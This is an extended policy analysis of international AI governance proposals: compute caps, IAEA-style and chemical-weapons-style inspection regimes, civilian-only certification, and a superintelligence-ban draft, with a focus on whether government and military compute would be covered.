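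The commenter also argued that if the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own critical projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, exceeding it is dangerous for MAGIC too. The commenter thought that people could accept a limit with no exceptions, even for national security or a cure for cancer, but not one that a supposedly more responsible group was allowed to cross.

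This last point seems especially strong for government-owned compute. Exempting one laboratory implies that good enough security and supervision can justify exceeding the cap, and a defence ministry would say that it has both.

Hausenloy and colleagues' best answer is that MAGIC would face limits on what it could build. It would first try to develop provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's most capable model at the time. It would move slowly to more capable systems if it succeeded, and stop building and wait for new evidence if it failed. Miotti's policy paper adds that world leaders, as well as MAGIC's researchers, would need compelling evidence of safety before going ahead.

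This weakens the dilemma. A cap for developers worldwide needs a wide safety margin because nobody can watch them all closely. One laboratory under constant supervision could plausibly do some useful work within that margin without much danger. But this answer depends on being able to recognize a safe system in advance. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and Miotti writes that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe.

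MAGIC would also judge its own work. In Miotti's version, it sets the cap, develops the tests and builds the systems. Approval by world leaders would be some check on it, but they might be impatient because they would have given up their own programs in return for the benefits MAGIC promised.

MAGIC's research could also weaken the cap. MAGIC might find ways to get the same abilities from smaller models, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that these methods could make the largest existing models much more capable if they became public. A ministry that stole such a method could build something dangerous on its own chips without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC could respond by lowering the cap, but it would first have to know that the method had leaked, and a lower cap would restrict more of what governments do with their own hardware.

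The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests an approach that answers more of the objection. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI, but nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures were available. That second limit would presumably bind the laboratory too, just as TAISC's higher cap binds its joint laboratory. No one would then be exempt where the danger is greatest, although a ministry could still ask why it may not do the very high-risk work itself. Scher and colleagues avoid that argument by making their cap a strict upper limit.

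## Agencies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

People who want an international inspectorate for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors use accounting and site visits, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. AI chips seem suited to the same treatment because inspectors can count them and they have both military and civilian uses. But the IAEA does not check the nuclear arsenals of the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain, and an AI agency that copied it closely would probably not check the leading powers' military chips either. Most drafters don't specify which parts of the IAEA they want to copy, so it is often unclear whether their proposals have this gap.

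### What the IAEA can inspect

Article III of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party except the five nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether on its territory, under its jurisdiction or "under its control anywhere". The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Mauricio Baker counts another five states that belong to no nuclear nonproliferation treaty.

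For non-nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards don't depend on who owns a facility. A science ministry's research reactor is covered just like a private power station. The important distinction is between peaceful and military use, because the treaty forbids these states to build nuclear weapons but not to use nuclear fuel in submarines.

Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model that the IAEA published in 1972 for its safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use. The state must first inform the agency and make clear that it has not promised to keep the material in peaceful use, and that none of it will go into nuclear weapons while it is exempt. The two sides then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The agency is still told the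 total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but its consent involves no "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. Australia and Brazil, which both plan to have nuclear-powered submarines, have begun discussing such arrangements with the agency.

An AI agency with a similar rule would know how many chips Arden's defence ministry had withdrawn, but its inspectors could not visit them. Other parties could at least see how much computing capacity was missing from the inspected total. However, the rule suits fuel better than chips. Submarine fuel stays in its reactor for years, while a chip can switch from weather forecasting to weapons design within a second, without leaving its rack. Arden would have to withdraw whole buildings rather than individual computing jobs, because a count based on jobs would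 be out of date by the time the agency received it.

All five nuclear-weapon states also let the IAEA inspect some of their facilities, but under voluntary agreements. During negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany, Japan and others worried that inspections would put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage. In response, President Johnson offered in December 1967 to accept safeguards in the United States as well.

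The resulting agreement, in force since 1980, excludes facilities associated with "activities with direct national security significance to the United States". The US government decides which facilities these are and gives the agency a list of the others, which it can change as it sees fit. The agency chooses which of the listed facilities to inspect. It has chosen only a few, since inspecting a country that may lawfully have nuclear weapons does little to prevent their spread.

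### A convention with one rule for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every party. Each party promises never to develop or possess chemical weapons and to destroy any that it has. Within 30 days of joining, it must declare its stockpiles, any plant that has produced chemical weapons since 1946, and any laboratory or test site that existed mainly to develop them. Most of this was military property. Russia and the United States declared the two largest stockpiles, and international inspectors verified the destruction of both.

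The convention also covers defensive military research. A party may make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks and antidotes, but it has to declare the laboratory and let inspectors in. This research is a closer parallel to AI than the stockpiles are, because most of the proposed AI treaties would let armies keep their chips and restrict only how they use them.

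If one party suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any location on the other's territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. The inspected state can't refuse, and it may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request.

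The inspected state can limit access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Under this "managed access", it may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers or restrict inspectors to a limited number of rooms that they choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance in another way. If a data center's computers were logged off, inspectors could learn little beyond the number of chips, so an AI treaty with similar rules would need another way to show what the chips had been used for.

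States have been wary of requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. None did so in the convention's first 25 years, even after Syria's 2013 declaration turned out to be incomplete. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A great power could sign an equally strict treaty on AI and write the same exception into its own law.

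### Arden's data centers under each model

A treaty that copied the nuclear rules would need a test for which states are exempt. Suppose it exempted every state whose developers had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by a certain date. The United States and China would qualify. The table shows what would happen to Arden's four data centers with and without the exemption. The last column assumes that a treaty that copied the chemical weapons rules would treat large data centers as the Chemical Weapons Convention treats defence laboratories.

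| Site | IAEA copy, Arden in the privileged class | IAEA copy, Arden an ordinary party | Chemical weapons copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry site | Arden declares nothing | Arden reports the number of chips; no inspection | Arden declares it; inspectors may enter |
| Leased site | Arden declares nothing | Arden reports the number of chips; no inspection | Arden declares it; inspectors may enter |
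| Telecom site | Inspectors may enter if Arden lists it and the agency picks it | Arden declares it; inspectors may enter | Arden declares it; inspectors may enter |
| Overseas site | Arden declares nothing; Belmar declares it if Belmar is an ordinary party | Arden and Belmar both have a duty to declare it | Arden and Belmar both have a duty to declare it |

If Arden belonged to the privileged class of states, the science ministry's site in Belmar would be its only government-owned data center that anyone had to declare. The agency would learn about that site because Belmar, which has no advanced AI of its own, would have to open its territory to inspectors. In Arden, the defence ministry could install as many chips at its own site as it could buy.

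### Who the AI proposals would inspect

OpenAI started much of this discussion in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The agency's authority would cover "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deploy and secure them.

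The post doesn't mention military projects, but "any effort" presumably includes a defence ministry's, which makes the proposal closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention than to the agency it names. As first steps, it suggests that companies adopt some of the rules voluntarily and that individual countries then impose them. Its main reason for having an agency is existential risk, which offers no obvious grounds for exempting a government.

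*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, describes four possible institutions. The most like the IAEA is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The rationale is that dangerous AI in one country can harm others, so each country has an interest in how the rest regulate their developers. The organization would mostly check regulators, so it would reveal the defence ministry's chips only if Arden's regulator had authority over the ministry. The agency in the 2025 proposal for an IAEA and an NPT for AI (the source of the allied training project in the previous section) would also monitor national regulation, so it would probably have the same limitation.

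*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an AI office in the UN secretariat, but no inspectorate. It accepted that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. It did not design that institution, so it left open whether a defence ministry would have to admit its inspectors.

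These proposals are mostly about companies because companies build the leading models. James Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, concludes from this that a binding treaty would need a way to make private laboratories comply, most likely through each state's own law. He also criticizes calls for binding rules as very abstract so far, with no detail on which activities to control. This criticism is too harsh for the compute-cap treaties but fits the IAEA proposals well.

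Altman's 2026 proposals are no more specific. At a summit in India in February, he again suggested "something like an IAEA", this time for international coordination, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was calling for a US-led forum that would agree on standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

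Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons get help with nuclear energy. James Baker suggests a similar exchange for AI, in which states without advanced AI industries get access to the best systems in return for accepting limits on their own development. This exchange could persuade Belmar to open its data centers, but it gives the United States, which already has the technology, no comparable reason to open its own.

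Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation methods that keep pace with the technology and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for stronger verification systems as well.

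In these fairly short news reports, neither man proposes an IAEA for AI or mentions a military AI program. Altman told the council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. This is a good argument for letting governments oversee companies, but it leaves open who would oversee the governments.

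Twenty-two political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published on the website of the President of Finland. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model, with independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

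The statement doesn't specify what this institution would verify. Because the duty to test falls on companies, it might check only their models. A ministry's model could cross a capability threshold just as easily, and an institution that convened states only over commercial models would miss it. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories.

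In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That schedule is ambitious. According to James Baker, more than ten years passed between the first UN discussions on supervising nuclear material and the IAEA's statute. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Guterres also warned that two countries and a limited number of companies can turn AI into a weapon. He said this in support of a ban on autonomous weapons, but it would also be a reason to inspect those two countries first.

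Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* favors the UN's aviation body as a model instead, arguing that governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the beginning, whereas AI, like air travel, is already part of daily life. For government-owned compute, this model would be worse, because the Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the aviation body, applies only to civil aircraft and excludes those in military, customs and police service. A faithful copy would exempt every state's military AI, including Belmar's.

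### Whether two tiers would be enough

India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because the treaty divides countries into two classes. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, objected that the treaty made nuclear weapons legitimate for five countries and illegitimate for the rest.

Similar complaints about AI have mostly concerned membership and access to the technology, rather than whose military sites inspectors may enter. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes Amodei's international plan, arguing that a risk as large as he describes needs governance beyond a single democratic coalition. It calls for the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central part in setting testing and reporting standards. Clément Delangue, head of the AI company Hugging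 Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was unequal power, including the gap between a few countries and everyone else.

The objection is more serious for inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards exist to stop more countries from getting a weapon that five already have, so it makes some sense to inspect everyone else. Many of the AI proposals concern a system that nobody has built and that perhaps nobody could control. A literal copy of the safeguards would exempt the states most likely to build it, so the two tiers would be ineffective as well as unfair.

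Ordinary parties would also have few ways to find out what the privileged ones were doing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data center inspections among the methods that need the inspected state's approval. Without that approval, Belmar would have to rely on national technical means, such as satellites. The United States and China could watch each other this way, but a small country with no satellites would struggle to watch either.

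The reply is that great powers won't accept anything stricter. James Baker notes that the United States and China have traditionally been reluctant to accept international law that limits their sovereignty or national security. Statements by US officials at the UN in September 2026 support him. President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council to share best practices rather than establish global regulation, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

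There is scepticism in Russia as well as in Washington. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, calls an IAEA for AI unlikely. He thinks verification is practically impossible, partly because states may keep their most advanced work secret, and he considers the Pentagon's position an important factor. If he is right, states may at best be able to negotiate an agency that leaves out the great powers' armed forces. Such an agency could still slow the spread of dangerous AI to more countries, which would be useful if misuse is the main worry.

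Mauricio Baker argues that a limited system makes a stronger one easier to achieve. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. Safeguards began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers let each other inspect intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI agency could similarly begin with civilian data centers and add military ones once governments had seen that inspectors could keep secrets.

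Safeguards became stricter mainly for the states that already had to accept them. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, policymakers greatly strengthened the search for secret facilities in non-nuclear-weapon states, but the IAEA gained no right to inspect the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the agency worked on a way for inspectors to verify surplus weapons material without learning classified details, but neither country put it into practice. An AI agency that began with weaker inspection rules for some states might well still have them fifty years later.

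The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, opened military sites to each other. Under their stronger treaties, according to Mauricio Baker, they reported the number, types and locations of the limited weapons, then checked the reports with satellites and on-site inspections. Baker found no known major failures in these systems. If two hostile governments could tell each other where their nuclear bases were, the location of a military data center shouldn't be too sensitive to share.

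The United States and China could make a similar arrangement for military compute and leave an agency to inspect everyone else. Before their leaders met in September 2026, the two countries had discussed a much smaller step, a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. A two-country arrangement would also leave Belmar relying on results it might never see, and it would last only as long as both governments wanted it. American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty that provided for them in 2023.

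The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence that great powers can accept equal rules. James Baker recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union reached a bilateral accord in 1990, in which they pledged to work towards a worldwide ban. The convention followed in 1993. Both countries could accept the same rules as everyone else because they had decided to give up their chemical weapons, whereas neither intended to give up its nuclear arsenal.

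Whether an AI treaty sets different rules for the great powers may depend on what it asks them to give up. If it regulates military AI that their armed forces already use, they will want to keep it, and an exemption seems very likely. If it bans superintelligence, which no state has, they have no arsenal to protect. MIRI's draft is a ban of this kind, and it borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the United States and Russia could destroy their declared nerve agents permanently, whereas armies under an AI treaty would keep their chips, so inspectors would have to keep returning.

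## Proposals limited to civilian AI or to private companies

Some drafters avoid the dispute over inspecting armies by excluding military AI. The main proposal of this kind, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), calls for an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check how well each state regulates its AI industry. States that failed the check would lose access to other members' markets.

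### Certifying states instead of companies

The scheme assumes that the leading AI states have their own regulators or soon will. These regulators would help other countries set up similar bodies and agree with them on minimum safety standards. The IAIO would turn the agreement into requirements for national regulators. It would then examine each state's laws and ability to enforce them, and certify the states that met the standards. A small state that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly.

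Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified state should require three licences:

- one for developing and deploying frontier models (general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety) above a compute threshold such as 10^24 FLOP;
- one for companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute;
- one for data centers above a certain size, such as 1,000 data-center chips, and for their operators.

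Miotti would ban models above 10^24 FLOP, but this proposal would allow them if the developer told its national regulator beforehand about the training data, methods and hardware, and if the developer or a third party evaluated the risks. A data center operator would have to account for every chip it bought from the manufacturers and report any customer that trained a frontier model. It could not provide computing power to unlicensed companies or projects.

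Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and they could also stop exporting AI chips to those states. In a stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a state that breaks the agreement, whereas they usually need it each time they want to punish one.

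Civil aviation already works roughly this way. The UN's aviation body audits how well states oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. The arrangement doesn't need a treaty, which *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists as an advantage. A few large markets could start it by changing their own trade laws.

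Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' anti-money-laundering rules. In 2022, 76% of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. This is decent evidence that outside assessment can get governments to change their laws, but weaker evidence about what governments do themselves, because a finance ministry that tightens the rules for banks is regulating someone else. The IAIO would have the same limitation, because states would have to give it information about their domestic regulation but not a list of their own data centers.

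### Which government chips count as civilian

The proposal treats an AI system as civilian unless it is "built under the direct authority of the state" and also serves a sensitive purpose, such as military or intelligence work. Government ownership alone does not exempt a system. Arden's science ministry would need a licence to train a large climate model, and the state-owned telecom firm would need one for its data center if it had more than 1,000 chips. The proposal therefore covers more government-owned compute than a treaty limited to private companies would.

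However, in the introduction Trager and colleagues distinguish civilian from military AI by the "application context of the technology", which is a test of how someone uses a system rather than who built it and why. Some projects are civilian under one test and military under the other.

| Project | Test of who builds it and why | Test of how it is used |
|---|---|---|
| The science ministry trains a climate model at the overseas site | Civilian | Civilian |
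| The defence ministry trains a targeting model at the ministry site | Exempt | Exempt |
| A company trains a general model, and the army later uses it for targeting | Civilian | Exempt in the army's hands |
| A company trains a code-breaking model under contract to an intelligence service | Unclear, because a customer may not have "direct authority" | Exempt |

The third case is probably the most common, since militaries buy a lot of commercial AI. Under the first test, the company would have to evaluate the model before the military received it. Under the second, the company would need a licence to sell the model to ordinary customers, but could claim an exemption for a version built only for the military.

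Neither test classifies chips, which can run civilian and military work on the same day. The data-center licence applies to buildings and their operators, and Trager and colleagues do not explain how to treat a building used for both. The ministry site is presumably exempt if it is used only for military work. The private owner of the leased site would need a licence and would have to account for its chips. Read literally, the rule against supplying unlicensed projects would also stop the owner from leasing the site to the defence ministry. Arden would surely write an exception into its licensing law, and the proposed standards do not clearly forbid one.

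A register of chips could fill part of this gap. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a register of who owns specialized AI hardware, with a unique identifier for each chip. That wording would include a defence ministry's chips. In a later passage, the IAIO tracks the location and ownership of "key inputs to civilian AI", which might exclude a ministry's chips. Trager and colleagues expect the information to help with future rules for non-civilian AI, so the wider register fits their purpose better. But they treat tracking as optional, and a state could be certified without it.

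The export rules would affect armies more directly than the licences would, because they apply to whole countries. If Arden lost its certificate, its defence ministry would have trouble importing chips, as would everyone else in the country. If Arden kept the certificate, the ministry could import as many chips as its suppliers' governments allowed, and the IAIO would have no authority over how the ministry used them. Certification could therefore help a state build up military compute, as long as it regulated its companies well.

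### The 2026 texts addressed to companies

Several prominent 2026 texts on slowing or supervising AI development focus on companies. None is a draft treaty or defines civilian AI. They mostly leave out government compute because they are about what the leading laboratories are doing.

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do much of the work of building new ones. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reads this as a request to prepare for future coordination rather than to slow down now. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

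Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the letter's signatories as saying that each company "and country" is under pressure not to slow down alone. But their request does not mention chips that governments or armies own. An international effort could still develop ways to count those chips.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. ANI's description of the steps does not mention government or military compute. Evaluators inside a company could see what it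 trains, including perhaps some work for a defence ministry, but not what the ministry trains on its own servers. Global cooperation might eventually cover those servers, but that would take a separate agreement between governments.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These terms are written for corporations and would not all fit a defence ministry, which has no board. The reported terms do not mention government or military compute, and they would not require the US government to disclose anything about its own data centers, even though Trump signed the accord.

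The US government has separate rules for military AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed in June, on AI in national security. The memorandum makes commanders and the heads of agencies accountable through a chain of command that ends with the president. All the supervision stays inside one government, so China would not learn from it how many chips the Pentagon has.

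### The dialogue between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could deal more directly with government-owned data centers and chips. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the two countries' September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. China's foreign ministry described it similarly, as a dialogue on risks and benefits with a separate channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

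In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Nothing he described would have either government declare its chips or data centers.

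The incident channel might still reveal something about military AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. A military's own AI could cause such an incident. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. A channel that depended on those reports could miss an accident at a ministry that trained its own models.

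A declaration of military compute seems unlikely to follow soon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate.

### Why leave armies out

Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they think civilian regulation should not have to wait for it. They still call regulating military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel. They point out that armies control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that competition between armies can be much more severe than competition between companies. States may take serious risks to get ahead, and those behind the technological frontier perhaps have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

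Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI mainly because companies lead the field. In 2022 the US government invested an estimated $3 billion in AI, compared with about $47 billion from American companies, and industry produced the overwhelming majority of leading models. They therefore expect serious risks to appear first in civilian AI. Their reasoning has held up fairly well, and the Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) still describes the most consequential capabilities as coming from frontier laboratories and startups. But Trager and colleagues add "at least for now", and companies' current lead does not rule out others training the next leading models.

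They also argue that arms control is slow and often fails, while existing international bodies offer models for regulating civilian AI. Recent events support their point about arms control. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, and negotiators had removed every reference to AI from the draft, according to the Arms Control Association. Making civilian rules depend on a military agreement might therefore delay them for a very long time.

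A narrower agreement should also attract more states. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an international AI organization, predicts that governments will at first be reluctant to give up authority over AI that affects national security, because the loss of sovereignty would be particularly great. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exclusions for defence and national security already recur across the jurisdictions it covers, and gives the European Union's AI Act as the clearest case. An international body that certified laws with these exclusions as they stand could start work sooner than one that first required parliaments to put their armies under a civilian regulator.

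But exempting military AI may not be enough to bring in the United States. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American delegation as rejecting global governance of AI altogether, which would include rules for civilian AI. Trager and colleagues would let a smaller group of countries start and use trade to draw in the rest. That might work on Belmar, but the threat of losing access to markets and chips would be much less persuasive without the United States, which has the largest AI industry.

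Trager and colleagues think that international inspectors with deep access to the most advanced companies would probably spread technical knowledge, whether by accident or through theft. Some scholars believe that states used the IAEA in this way. In their proposal, national regulators would therefore deal with the companies and act as a "firewall" between them and the international body. This supports certifying states instead of inspecting companies. It does not by itself justify exempting armies, though it suggests that military secrets would be even harder to handle. However, reporting the number of chips at a site reveals much less than letting someone study a model, so secrecy is a better reason to limit inspection than to refuse any declaration.

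Finally, civilian rules could prepare the way for military ones. Armies rely on civilian technology and supply chains, so better standards for companies should make some military systems safer too. Governments could also test monitoring methods on companies before using them on armies. Trager, Kreps and Harack say they exclude military and intelligence systems from *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* because they expect those systems to need a distinct regulatory approach. The history of nuclear inspections is a reason for caution, since the five recognized nuclear powers never had to accept the stricter rules that followed.

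### How an exemption could weaken the civilian rules

The separation between civilian and military infrastructure is already breaking down. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that armed forces increasingly depend on commercial cloud computing, general-purpose models and civilian researchers. It focuses mostly on the laws of war, under which a civilian data center can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. It recommends disclosing military funding and keeping military models and infrastructure separate from civilian ones. Without that separation, a treaty limited to civilian AI would have to distinguish between civilian and military uses of the same chips.

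This makes it easy to relabel civilian computing as military. Suppose a company in Arden has a licensed data center with 10,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours. Arden's defence ministry could rent the data center on a Friday evening, train a model for military use and return it on Monday. The run would fall outside the civilian rules, so nobody would have to evaluate the model. Arden's regulator might hear about the run from the company, but the regulator would have no duty to tell Belmar or the IAIO.

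Defining "civilian" by owner or by user would only partly solve this, as the leased site shows. A register that tracked every chip, whatever its owner or purpose, would be more robust, especially if states had to report moving chips into exempt work. Nuclear safeguards have a similar rule for material that a state withdraws for a permitted military use.

The exemption could also cover an entire company. If Arden's government took over a private laboratory halfway through a training run and gave it a military purpose, the project would count as AI "built under the direct authority of the state". The license would no longer apply, even if the chips, staff and partly trained model stayed where they were. The IAIO could hardly withdraw Arden's certificate for using an exemption that the standards allowed.

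Governments can already intervene in private AI development without taking over a company. In 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities, Fortune reports. Both cases involved the release of models rather than their training, but they show how much a government can demand from a laboratory it doesn't own. It isn't clear when such demands would amount to "direct authority".

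A takeover would also undo the argument from the private sector's lead, which works only while the most dangerous projects remain private. Strict civilian rules would give both laboratories and governments a reason to move those projects out of the private sector. A laboratory might welcome a military contract to avoid needing a licence, and a government that wanted a more capable model than the rules allowed would have a legal way to get one. The exemption would become more valuable as civilian standards became stricter.

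Even if Arden never used the exemption, Belmar would have trouble believing it. The survey of twenty jurisdictions leaves military AI out of its count because governments often don't publish the rules for it, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Similarly, Belmar would see Arden's companies following the chip rules but would know nothing about the ministry site. Belmar's generals would then have a reason to hedge, as they would under a cap that nobody verifies.

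Trager and colleagues could reply that this suspicion already exists and that their scheme wouldn't make it worse. That is true while armies have little advanced AI of their own, but it becomes less convincing as the rules slow companies down, because an exempt program would then need less time to catch up with them. A state could ease its rivals' fears by reporting the total number of chips in exempt use without saying where they are or what they compute. Belmar would still have to decide whether to believe the number, but could check it against sales records and its own intelligence.

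## What the superintelligence-prohibition drafts require states to declare

On 18 November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. It would have states declare far more about their chips than Miotti's treaty would, and it has no military exemption like the one Trager and colleagues propose. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. States would declare nearly the same things under both drafts, but to different bodies.

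### A ban that binds the state itself

In Article I, each party promises that it "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" superintelligence. It separately promises to prevent such development within its "borders and jurisdictions". The first promise binds Arden's defence ministry directly, whether or not Arden's laws on AI companies cover the army.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It presumes that any developer who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build it. A ministry that trained a logistics model with 10^25 FLOP without authorization therefore could not defend itself by saying the model was only meant for logistics.

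Article IV bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Training any model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so the lower limit would apply if Arden's army adapted a commercial model it had bought years earlier. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, which closes the loophole in Miotti's definition of FLOP.

Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP starts, each party must also report it to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which coordinates the agreement's inspections. This applies to runs by "the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction". The report includes the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The CTB can ask for copies of the model during training and for the finished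 model.

A defence ministry would probably find this much harder to accept than a count of its chips. A thousand H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in under three hours, so Arden would have to report almost any serious training run at the ministry site. The draft does offer some protection, since inspectors can't remove storage devices or data, and the CTB's access to the training data is supervised and logged. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues list classified data among the things these rules should protect, which suggests they expected some of the runs to be government projects.

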